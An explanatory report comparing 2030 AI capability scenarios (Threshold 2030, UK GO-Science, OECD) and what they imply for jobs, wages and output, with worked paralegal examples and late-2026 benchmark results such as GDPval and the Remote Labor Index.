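# Economic scenarios for AI in 2030: narrow superhuman systems and general replacements for cognitive labour

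## What an AI capability scenario is and what economists measure with it

An AI capability scenario describes what AI systems can do by a given date. Economists use it as a starting assumption. For example, they might suppose that in 2030 AI can review any commercial contract as well as an experienced lawyer, then work out how that would affect the country's output, pay and the number of people in work. The economist Anton Korinek uses scenarios in *The Economics of Transformative AI* because nobody agrees how fast the technology will improve. Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared a "business as usual" case, where automation continues as gradually as in past decades, with two cases where AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives in five years or in twenty.

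Most of these scenarios concern cognitive labour, meaning paid work that people do mainly by thinking, communicating and using a computer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, counts management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive occupations, but not construction workers or electricians. About 62 percent of American workers do cognitive work, according to the division used in Anthropic's public companion to the paper, *What will our economic future look like?*

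### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future without claiming, as a forecast does, that it will happen, so a different outcome does not prove it wrong. A scenario can still be poor if its parts contradict each other or if it leaves out the case that matters most. Korinek and colleagues write that their three scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

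A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected conditional and unconditional forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. They asked what people expected to happen to the US economy, and what they would expect if AI progress turned out to be "rapid", with systems surpassing humans on many cognitive and physical tasks.

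The two sorts of forecast fit together arithmetically. If *p(s)* is the chance that someone gives to scenario *s*, and *g(s)* is the growth they would expect in it, then their overall forecast is

expected growth = Σ *p(s)* × *g(s)*, summed over all the scenarios.

Suppose one forecaster gives very capable AI a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 12 percent a year with it and 2 percent without it. Another gives it a 50 percent chance and expects growth of 4 percent with it and 2 percent without it. Both arrive at an overall forecast of 3 percent, which doesn't show that the first doubts the technology while the second doubts its economic effect. Conditional forecasts show this disagreement, but nobody can score a forecast whose condition is never met, and the answers depend heavily on how the question describes the AI. Organisers therefore take care over the description. Those of the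 Threshold 2030 conference, for example, gave economists three written levels of capability to reason from.

Economists can also calculate conditional answers with a model instead of asking people for their judgement. A modeller writes down what AI can do, adds assumptions about firms and workers, and computes the result. Anyone who rejects an assumption can change it and run the model again, which is harder to do with a survey respondent's judgement.

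### From capability to jobs

Economists use different methods but follow roughly the same chain of reasoning. What AI can do (capability) and how far employers and workers use it (adoption) determine which tasks AI performs. This affects output, which then affects wages and employment.

Korinek and colleagues distinguish a task, such as reviewing a contract, from an instance of the task, which is one review of one contract. AI may be able to do the task while people still handle most instances, because only some law firms have bought the software. Suppose AI can do half of all cognitive work (its capability), and employers use it on two fifths of the occasions where it would serve (its adoption). AI then takes part in a fifth of the work. If it halves the cost of that fifth, the first-pass saving is a tenth of the total cost.

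Even the tenth is provisional, because its effect on output depends on whether the work AI doesn't affect can keep up. Economists summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

The link between output and jobs is even weaker. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises and employment falls. Tawil expects this pattern where demand for the product is more or less fixed. Where lower prices bring in many more customers, the same technology can leave as many people in work as before, or more. Employment also depends on how long displaced workers spend retraining and looking for work, since a software engineer can't become an electrician in a month.

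Tawil attributes the sharp differences between job forecasts to these same unknowns: how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads, how well it substitutes for people, how firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. Two economists can therefore agree about the technology of 2030 and still disagree about jobs. The chain also includes feedback, since AI that speeds up research may produce better AI. Korinek and colleagues let AI speed up the discovery of new ideas but leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

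### A paralegal's job, task by task

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a law firm is helping one company buy another, for example, one of a paralegal's tasks is to read the target company's contracts and list every clause that lets a customer cancel if the company changes owner. This task is well-scoped because the inputs (the contracts) and the end product (the list) are clear, and a second reader can check the list against the contracts. Summarising a witness's testimony and checking that the citations in a brief are correct are also well-scoped tasks.

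Other parts of the paralegal's week don't fit it. The paralegal notices that two contracts mention a side letter that nobody has supplied, works out who at the other company might have it, and asks in a way that doesn't alarm them. When a closing date moves, the paralegal has to reorder everything else. The paralegal also has to judge which few problems are worth a partner's attention at eleven at night. No one hands over these jobs with inputs attached, and it may take months to find out whether they were done well. Much of this is task integration, which means combining many tasks, responsibilities and people into a finished piece of work.

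Turning such a list into a headcount requires further assumptions. Suppose the well-scoped tasks fill 25 hours of a 40-hour week and AI takes over all of them. A firm with eight paralegals then has 15 hours of work left for each, or 120 hours in total, which three people could cover. This calculation assumes that the remaining hours can be combined into fewer jobs. They may not be, since the paralegal spotted the missing side letter because they had read the contracts. The calculation also assumes that clients send no extra work when legal services get cheaper.

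AI can automate a task by doing it alone, or augment a worker by helping them do it faster or better. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a nurse, drawing on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. AI may automate charting a patient's vital signs or ordering the ward's supplies, and it may augment the nurse's drafting of discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It also creates new work, such as checking how well an AI system triages new arrivals. The paralegal's work on contracts could be automated, if the firm accepts the AI's list of clauses as it stands, or augmented, if the paralegal goes through a marked-up draft.

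Augmentation can reduce demand for workers, though people often assume it is harmless to them. If AI help lets one paralegal do the work of two, and the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs fewer paralegals even though AI has not fully taken over any task.

### The outcome measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces, and in the United States it is more than $30 trillion a year. After inflation, it grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is a poor basis for comparison because estimates are revised and growth varies widely between quarters. The Bureau first estimated 3.4 percent for that quarter, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3%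 pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly rates as low as 0.1 percent since the start of 2025. A better comparison for the scenarios is the growth that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 0.8 percent for private business outside farming in 2025, down from 1.5 percent in 2024. Output grew by 2.6 percent and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, a difference that does not exactly match the TFP figure because of rounding. The measure matters for AI because a boom in data-centre construction raises GDP, and later the capital stock, without anyone becoming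 more productive. A rise in TFP would not by itself show that AI was the cause, since TFP also reflects economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms and other efficiency gains.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, with the rest going to the owners of capital. For US businesses outside farming, it was 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics). Anthropic's scenarios cover the whole economy and start from a labour share of about 60 percent, so any fall in them is measured from 60 percent, not 52.8. Workers' total income can still rise when their share falls. If output rises by 20 percent while the share drops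 from 60 to 55 percent, workers' total income rises by 10 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings in the private sector were $38.10 in November 2026, 3.0 percent higher than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation. It also gives the two main measures of work. The labour force participation rate, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work, was 61.8 percent. The unemployment rate, the share of the labour force without a job, was 4.0 percent.

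The unemployment rate can understate job losses from AI because the Bureau counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job in November but did not meet that test. Someone who loses an office job to AI and gives up looking lowers the participation rate and is no longer counted as unemployed. Whatever the cause, unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the past year even though the share of adults with a job also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent.

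### Two kinds of system

The scenarios differ most in whether AI does tasks or whole jobs. A narrow superhuman system outperforms people at most well-defined tasks, but people still have to choose the tasks, connect the results and oversee the work. "Narrow" refers to the scope of each task, so one system might still review contracts, write software and read X-rays. At a law firm, it would review ten thousand contracts overnight and miss less than any paralegal, but someone would still have to track down a missing side agreement. The firm could then close deals only as fast as its staff could do the remaining work. The people who do that work could earn more because it is scarce, or less if the firm needs far fewer of them.

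A general drop-in replacement can take over a cognitive worker's whole job without the employer redesigning the job around it. The firm would give the system an email account, access to the files and the instructions a new recruit gets, and the system would find out about the side letter and chase it. Tawil reports that some researchers call these systems "drop-in remote workers". The supply of cognitive labour would no longer depend on how many people there are, because a firm could add capacity by paying for more computing. Paralegals would then have to compete on pay with the cost of running the AI. Physical work, licensing rules that reserve some decisions for professionals, and customers who prefer to deal with a person would still impose limits. Tawil also expects employers with a workforce of AI agents to keep teams of people, at first, to direct the agents and check their work.

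### Why 2030

Scenario authors usually set their questions in 2030. From late 2026, that is near enough for current trends to be informative. Most of the people who will be working then are working now, and companies are already building many of the data centres that will run the AI. The industry's boldest predictions are also for this period. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that some leaders of AI companies have suggested that AI could match human intelligence in less than five years.

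Four years is still long enough for the scenarios to diverge. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about 8 percent larger after four years, and one that grows by 6 percent is about 26 percent larger. A four-point gap in growth could be mistaken for noise in a single quarter, as the recent GDP figures show, but not over four years.

Scenarios that run past 2030 would have to address questions that most of these exercises leave aside. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model rapid progress in robotics, which would extend the effects to physical work. They also point out that the economy needs time to build new capital. In standard long-run models, it eventually builds as much as it can use, and the gains from new technology go to wages. Until then, part of the gains goes to the owners of scarce capital. In the same model, office workers' pay could therefore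 fall by 2030 and everyone's pay could still be higher later.

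## How the capability levels for 2030 are defined

The organisers of Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, wrote a short version of the contrast between AI that does tasks and AI that does whole jobs. Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hosted the event with money from the Future of Life Institute. They gave 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters three descriptions of AI in 2030. For many of the exercises, the participants had to reason from these descriptions and leave aside their own views on how fast the technology would improve. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, set out the three levels:

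1. AI systems are stronger versions of the language models of 2024, with similar limits. They mostly respond to people's directions and don't take the initiative.
2. AI systems get better results than people on 95 percent of well-scoped tasks. They do not outperform people at task integration, at handling responsibilities with many sides to them, or at communicating with other people, and they still need oversight.
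3. AI systems match or beat people at every kind of cognitive labour and can serve as drop-in replacements in nearly all jobs.

The second level is the narrow superhuman system and the third is the general drop-in replacement. The second level is defined more broadly than it seems. A system that coordinates a project exactly as well as an average manager still fits the definition, because it does not outperform people at task integration. If it also costs less than the manager, a firm might replace the manager anyway. Most readers take the second level to mean that AI is clearly worse than people at task integration, and that reading is what makes the level economically interesting.

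### What the participants wrote and what they forecast

The participants wrote more than 100 pages about the three levels. For the first level, they described modest unemployment, lower pay in creative industries and only slight changes to wages elsewhere. For the third, they described unemployment of up to 40 percent, governments paying everyone a basic income, and AI almost completely displacing people from cognitive work. Their descriptions of the second level fell between these two. In general, they expected AI to take over jobs in transport and technology quickly, and to assist people in skilled manual trades and prestigious professions.

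The 40 percent figure is the top of a range from a writing exercise. It reflects what some participants could imagine at level three, which is far from what the group expected. When asked to forecast from their own beliefs about AI, the participants predicted 6 percent more physicians and 9 percent fewer programmers by 2030. They expected the global labour share to hold steady, median income to grow roughly on trend, and global unemployment to rise by 2 percent. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the unemployment figure means two percentage points, which would put tens of millions more people out of work, or 2 percent of the existing rate, which would be a much smaller increase.

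These forecasts are compatible with the 40 percent. Suppose a participant expected unemployment of 40 percent at level three and 5 percent otherwise. An overall forecast of 7 percent would then imply that they gave level three about a 6 percent chance. Someone who thought level three much more likely could reach the same forecast by assuming that few employers would use such systems by 2030, and the participants did expect AI to spread slowly.

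On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams of what would drive outcomes such as productivity and inequality, and used level three to make numerical predictions. Level three doesn't specify any of the four things that the group working on the spread of AI said would decide how much cognitive work AI automated: who had access to it, what regulators allowed, how well organisations used it, and how its cost compared with a person's.

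The participants also debated the labour share. Those who expected it to fall pointed to call centres, content creation and transport, where they saw AI shifting from helping workers to replacing them. Those who expected it to rise said that AI would make workers more productive and that cheaper goods would make their pay go further. Most settled near "no change by 2030", partly because they thought the share had stayed flat through earlier upheavals such as the internet. The long fall in the American labour share casts doubt on that claim. The slow spread of AI is a better reason to expect little change by 2030.

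### How the British government builds its scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes scenarios for officials in every department, so it has to describe much more than what AI can do. It quickly drew up its first set in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method, which drew on more than 70 experts.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. For each group, they wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Choosing one outcome from each pair gives 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations whose outcomes didn't fit together well, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help pick a final five that were varied and interesting.

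The consistency tests removed only the most inconsistent combinations. The experts thought that very capable AI would most naturally go with tight control by big technology companies, because of the data and computing it needs, but one of the final five scenarios combined the highest capability score with the most open access. The vote did not measure likelihood either, so the number of scenarios with mass job losses does not indicate how likely such losses are. GO-Science also left out any new action by the British government and any largely benign future, because it wanted officials to have problems to solve. The set is therefore gloomier than a fair sample of possible futures would be.

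In June 2026 GO-Science replaced these scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it made with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new set keeps the method but has six uncertainties, because the team separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. They scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

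The five new scenarios share three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Capability trajectory | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 (slows) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 (slows) | 1 | 3 | 3 | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
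| Augmented Growth | 2 (continues) | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | 2 (continues) | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | 3 (takes off) | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels |

The two middle scenarios have identical AI. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, about half of businesses adopt AI, and most firms use it to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most businesses adopt it at unprecedented speed and automate many roles that can be done remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Because GO-Science assumed these differences, the scenarios show that employment depends on more than AI's capability level, but not which outcome is likelier.

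### What AI can do on each British trajectory

On the first trajectory, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It writes nearly all code and finishes work in these fields that would take an experienced person days. On well-scoped tasks it performs about as well as a competent human assistant. It is weak at open-ended work and original ideas, and it doesn't retain skills it learns after release. Skilled people remain better at setting goals, negotiating, building relationships and making sensitive judgements, and they sometimes have to step in. Robots do precise, repetitive work in controlled places such as factories.

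At the second level, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. People set the general direction, and the AI works on projects that might take an experienced person a month or longer. It emails the people involved, keeps a consistent identity and learns enough about them to sustain a working relationship. Its errors are rare enough for people to trust it. Robots do some jobs in changeable surroundings, though few work outside industry.

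In the third trajectory, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It learns continuously, pursues goals over any length of time and coordinates with other AI systems faster than people can follow. Its errors are exceptionally rare. Robots handle complex tasks in many industries. Some things still take time, such as clinical trials, which run faster than ever but continue to delay new drugs.

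No British trajectory matches the second level in Threshold 2030, the narrow superhuman system. On the first trajectory, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. On the second, it can already maintain relationships with colleagues and clients, which the narrow superhuman system by definition does poorly. Economists who want to study that system have to place it between these two trajectories.

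The trajectories also suggest that AI can replace jobs without reaching Threshold 2030's third level, at which it matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks. In Transformation Economy, AI that is only as good as an average person, but much cheaper, puts large numbers of office workers out of a job. A firm deciding whether to replace a paralegal compares the AI with that paralegal, not with the best lawyer in the country.

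### The OECD's nine indicators

AI is good at some things and poor at others, which a single capability score would hide. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses nine indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The working paper, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

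| Indicator | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
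| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. It matters a great deal for whole jobs, because a system that can't tell when it has gone wrong needs someone to watch it. The 2030 scores are illustrative and have no units an economist could use in a model, since moving from 3 to 4 on problem solving doesn't correspond to any number of hours or dollars.

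Hobbs and colleagues also estimate, for each scenario, the longest tasks that AI completes more than half of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In software engineering, the figures for mid-2030 are 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and over a month if it accelerates. For navigating real websites to reach a goal, they are 4 minutes, 1 hour, 14 days and over a month.

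These numbers come from extending past trends. In the stalled scenario, AI reaches twice the task length of 2025 and stays there. If progress continues, task lengths keep doubling at the current rate, which for software has been once every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each comes 10 percent faster. Small differences in the doubling rate therefore determine whether AI can manage two days of programming or 24 days.

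The "days" appear to be 24 hours long. The stalled figure of 4 hours implies a starting point of 2 hours in 2025. Doubling that every seven months until mid-2030 gives between 500 and 600 hours, which is about 24 days round the clock, or more than twelve ordinary working weeks. Reading the figure as 24 working days would underestimate the scenario by a factor of about three.

The lowest scenario's programming figure soon became too low to be a possible plateau. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By that month, according to figures from the testing organisation METR that GO-Science quotes, leading systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with the same 50 percent success rate, three times the limit in the stalled scenario. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and software is only one of the seven kinds of task in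 the paper.

Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to the four scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like the slower or the continuing path, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop where AI companies, unions and civil society groups worked through two scenarios for 2030 based partly on the OECD's.

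### The definitions side by side

The table leaves out the levels at which AI changes least.

| Level | Breadth | Reliability | Autonomy | Cost | Physical work | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2030, level 2 | 95% of well-scoped tasks | Better results than people | Needs oversight | Not stated | Not stated | Not included |
| Threshold 2030, level 3 | All cognitive labour | At least as good as people | Can fill a job | Not stated | Unclear | Not included |
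| UK trajectory 1 | A minority of cognitive tasks | People step in at times | Days-long tasks in checkable fields | Affordable, with no comparison to wages | Repetitive tasks in controlled places | Set by scenario |
| UK trajectory 2 | Most cognitive tasks, at average human level | Errors rare enough for trust | Month-long projects under general direction | Far below a worker's in Transformation Economy | Some, mostly in industry | Set by scenario |
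| UK trajectory 3 | Virtually all cognitive tasks, above expert level | Errors exceptionally rare | Goals of any length | Far below a worker's | Complex tasks in many industries | Set by scenario |
| OECD, Progress Slows | Well-scoped tasks of hours or days | Often close to people's | People scope the tasks and review the results | Not stated | 2 out of 5 | Left open |
| OECD, Progress Continues | Many month-long professional tasks, if digital | High | Works within bounds that people set | Not stated | 3 out of 5 | Left open |
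| OECD, Progress Accelerates | Most or all cognitive abilities | Very high | Pursues and revises broad goals | Not stated | 4 out of 5 | Left open |

For an economist, the most serious gap in these definitions is that they leave out cost. A system that can do everything a paralegal does fits the third level from Threshold 2030 whether it costs $300,000 a year or $3,000, but it would displace hardly any paralegals at the higher price and a great many at the lower one. GO-Science explicitly assumes that using AI for a job becomes significantly cheaper than employing a person in its scenarios with high adoption and displacement. Much of the job loss in those scenarios depends on this assumption, which GO-Science calls highly uncertain.

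The definition of level three is also unclear about physical work. The organisers of Threshold 2030 defined the level by cognitive labour but said that its AI could replace people in nearly all jobs. By Anthropic's count, about 38 percent of American workers do something other than cognitive work. Either level three includes very good robots, which the description never mentions, or "nearly all jobs" should read "nearly all office jobs". Participants who assumed that robots were included would reasonably have forecast higher unemployment. This ambiguity also matters when comparing surveys, because the Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid" scenario, the fastest of three, covers physical tasks as well.

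The three exercises treat adoption differently. In Threshold 2030, participants make their own assumptions about it. Hobbs and colleagues allow that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public uptake. GO-Science sets the level of adoption in each scenario. It generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but warns that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this. A job-loss figure from a GO-Science scenario therefore already accounts for adoption, and discounting it further for slow uptake would count the delay twice.

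### What "95 percent of tasks" measures

The 95 percent figure in Threshold 2030's second level has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to count tasks. Suppose the paralegal whose well-scoped tasks fill 25 hours of a 40-hour week has 20 such tasks, and AI outperforms people at 19 of them, or 95 percent. If each task takes the same time, AI outperforms people on 23.75 hours of work, or 59 percent of the week. If the one remaining task takes 10 hours, that falls to 15 hours, or 38 percent.

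The count also depends on how whoever draws up the list divides the work into tasks. If they split the remaining task into five, AI beats people at 19 of 24 tasks, or 79 percent, and the same system no longer qualifies for the second level.

Economists get round this by weighting. If *w* is a task's share of working time, and *a* is 1 where AI does the task better than people and 0 where it doesn't, then

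share of work where AI is better = Σ *w* × *a*, summed over all the tasks.

Splitting a task no longer changes the answer, because the pieces have the same total weight as the whole, but the choice of weights still matters. Hours suit a question about how many people a firm needs, while wages suit a question about firms' costs because they give more weight to what highly paid people do. Either way, the sum has to cover all of the paralegal's work, including the 15 hours of chasing and rearranging that the organisers' 95 percent leaves out because they never counted as well-scoped.

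The organisers also didn't say which people AI has to beat. GO-Science distinguishes average people from experts, and that difference separates its second and third trajectories. Beating people at a task doesn't mean doing it correctly every time, either. A system that misses one cancellation clause in 50 outperforms a paralegal who misses one in 20, but a firm that has promised its client a complete list still needs someone to check for missed clauses.

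### What "narrow" means

In the older and more common sense, a narrow system handles one subject. GO-Science's glossary defines narrow AI as systems trained for a single task or a limited range of tasks. The standard example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its makers can't simply move the method to another science, because few fields have as much suitable data.

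The AI in Threshold 2030's second level is narrow only in the scope of each task, and it can cover many subjects. A system that is superhuman at most well-scoped tasks changes part of almost every office job, whereas a superhuman AlphaFold changes the work of structural biologists and drug designers. An economist who takes "narrow" to mean limited to one subject will misread the scenario and expect small effects confined to a few industries.

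Official scenarios have used the word loosely too. In the 2023 British set, the scenario called AI Disrupts the Workforce had capable narrow systems spreading across business sectors. GO-Science scored their capability at 4 out of 5, where 5 was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. GO-Science reasoned that firms might find narrow systems easier to fit into their existing processes. The closest scenario in the 2026 set is Transformation Economy, but its job losses come from general systems that can do most of a remote worker's tasks.

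*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, had already offered a way to avoid this confusion by rating AI systems separately on performance and generality. Performance ran from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. The paper defined the levels in between by comparison with skilled adults, so an "expert" system had to do at least as well as the top tenth of them. Generality had only two levels, narrow and general. The paper rated AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT as emerging and general. It put autonomy on a separate scale, because people partly choose how much freedom to give a system.

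The grid shows that an AI system's level of skill can vary independently of its breadth. It also shows what was new about Threshold 2030's second level, which fits neither column well. A system at that level covers far too many subjects for the narrow column, but it falls short of the general one because so much cognitive work doesn't arrive as a well-scoped task. Describing it requires a further distinction between the range of subjects a system covers and the range of ways people can give it work.

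### Systems between the levels

Hobbs and colleagues give two variants of each scenario because real systems may not improve evenly. Both variants of the stalled scenario start from the same scores and add a single point. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", the point goes to problem solving. AI gets much better at mathematics, coding or supporting a diagnosis, but it loses track during longer work and can't carry out a series of tasks. In "Simple AI Agents", the point goes to metacognition. AI can't solve harder problems than before, but it keeps track of its own progress and can do simple computer work unsupervised.

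A law firm would use the two systems quite differently, even though their average across the nine indicators would be the same. It could give the first difficult contracts, as long as a paralegal prepared the questions and collected the answers. The second could chase signatures and file documents all day, but lawyers would still handle the difficult contracts.

Another variant, "Forgetful AI", has strong creativity and self-monitoring but poor memory. It could finish a long piece of work for a client without learning how that client likes things done. Threshold 2030's second level doesn't list forgetting among its AI's weaknesses, but forgetting would keep people in their jobs, because someone would have to remember on the AI's behalf. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted also thought general and specialised systems might develop side by side. A firm could then buy a general assistant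 for most of its work and a specialised system for the rest, and the two together might do a job that neither could do alone.

Timing also creates in-between cases. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI reaches its full capability only from 2029, so the scenarios for 2030 describe an economy that has had the technology for about a year. The descriptions at Threshold 2030 give no arrival date, so participants could have imagined drop-in replacements arriving in 2027, with three years of hiring, firing and reorganising to consider, or in December 2029, with almost none.

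## Which level AI systems have reached by the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, AI does most well-scoped office tasks about as well as an expert, and it fails most complete freelance projects. That puts it much nearer to the narrow superhuman system than to the general drop-in replacement, though it has not fully reached either level. Five measurements help to tell the two apart:

- how well AI does well-scoped tasks, where both kinds of system should beat people
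- how often it completes whole projects
- how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same work, because an employer who can't count on that has to keep checking
- how long a piece of work it can manage without supervision
- what it costs compared with a person, which neither definition mentions but every employer will ask.

### Well-scoped tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from the AI company OpenAI, is the broadest measure of well-scoped office work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks that resemble their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. An AI system and a professional each do the task, and other experts choose the result they prefer or call it a tie.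 The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each.

When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, the best systems were approaching the experts' quality. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied another 14 percent. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so a combined win and tie rate of 74 percent is probably too low for the end of the year.

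That 74 percent is a share of comparisons, so it isn't comparable with the 95 percent in Threshold 2030's second level, which is a share of tasks. Suppose one AI system won six comparisons out of ten at every kind of task, because quality varies between attempts and experts disagree. It would be better than people at all of the tasks. A second system that always won at six kinds of task in ten and always lost at the rest would be better at only 60 percent of them, but GDPval would give both systems the same score.

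GDPval's tasks are also tidier than office work. Brand and Burnham note that each one comes with exactly the information it needs, and that the AI never has to ask anyone a question. They compare it with APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and corporate law tasks where the relevant documents are mixed in with other clients' files. Professionals need only about two hours for each task, yet the best AI scored 30 percent in February 2026. The extra files may not explain the whole difference, because APEX-Agents was deliberately designed to be difficult for AI. Still, the files a paralegal works with are more like those in APEX-Agents than those in GDPval.

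### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has surpassed people most on problems that can be stated precisely and checked by a computer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had never managed to prove. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

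The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read. Nobody had to read it, because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People contributed a good deal. Bernhard Riemann posed the question, later mathematicians developed the theory around it, and programmers built the checker. Alpöge guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Others ran independent checks.

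A narrow superhuman system is at its best when someone gives it a clear problem, it solves the problem better than any person could, and the answer is easy to check. A law firm has very few problems like that. No program can tell the firm, for example, whether a paralegal picked the right three issues to put in front of a partner.

### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can finish work that a client paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which the research organisation Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI. It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on the hiring platform Upwork. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each and billed about $600. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different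 stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's at least as good.

The best system passed 2.5 percent of the projects at launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 percent.

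Some of the improvement came from giving the AI systems more time and better tools. Early runs had a time limit of one hour, while newer runs allow up to 24 hours and provide more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticises drafts. But these changes were not enough by themselves. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent, although it already had a much longer time limit and more software.

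The low scores are evidence against the view that AI has already reached Threshold 2030's second level, the narrow superhuman system, as well as the view that it is a drop-in replacement. They count against both because each RLI project is long but well scoped, with a written brief, all the files it needs and a finished product for comparison. However, the index is weighted heavily towards design, video and other work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. AI is weak at visual work and uses design software poorly, so a similar set of legal or accounting projects might give quite different results.

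A high score on the RLI would not prove that AI can replace workers. Brand and Burnham argue that an AI could pass nearly all of these tests and still change people's jobs rather than replace them, because people would spend their time planning, delegating and checking. The RLI also doesn't test whether an AI can find out what a client wants.

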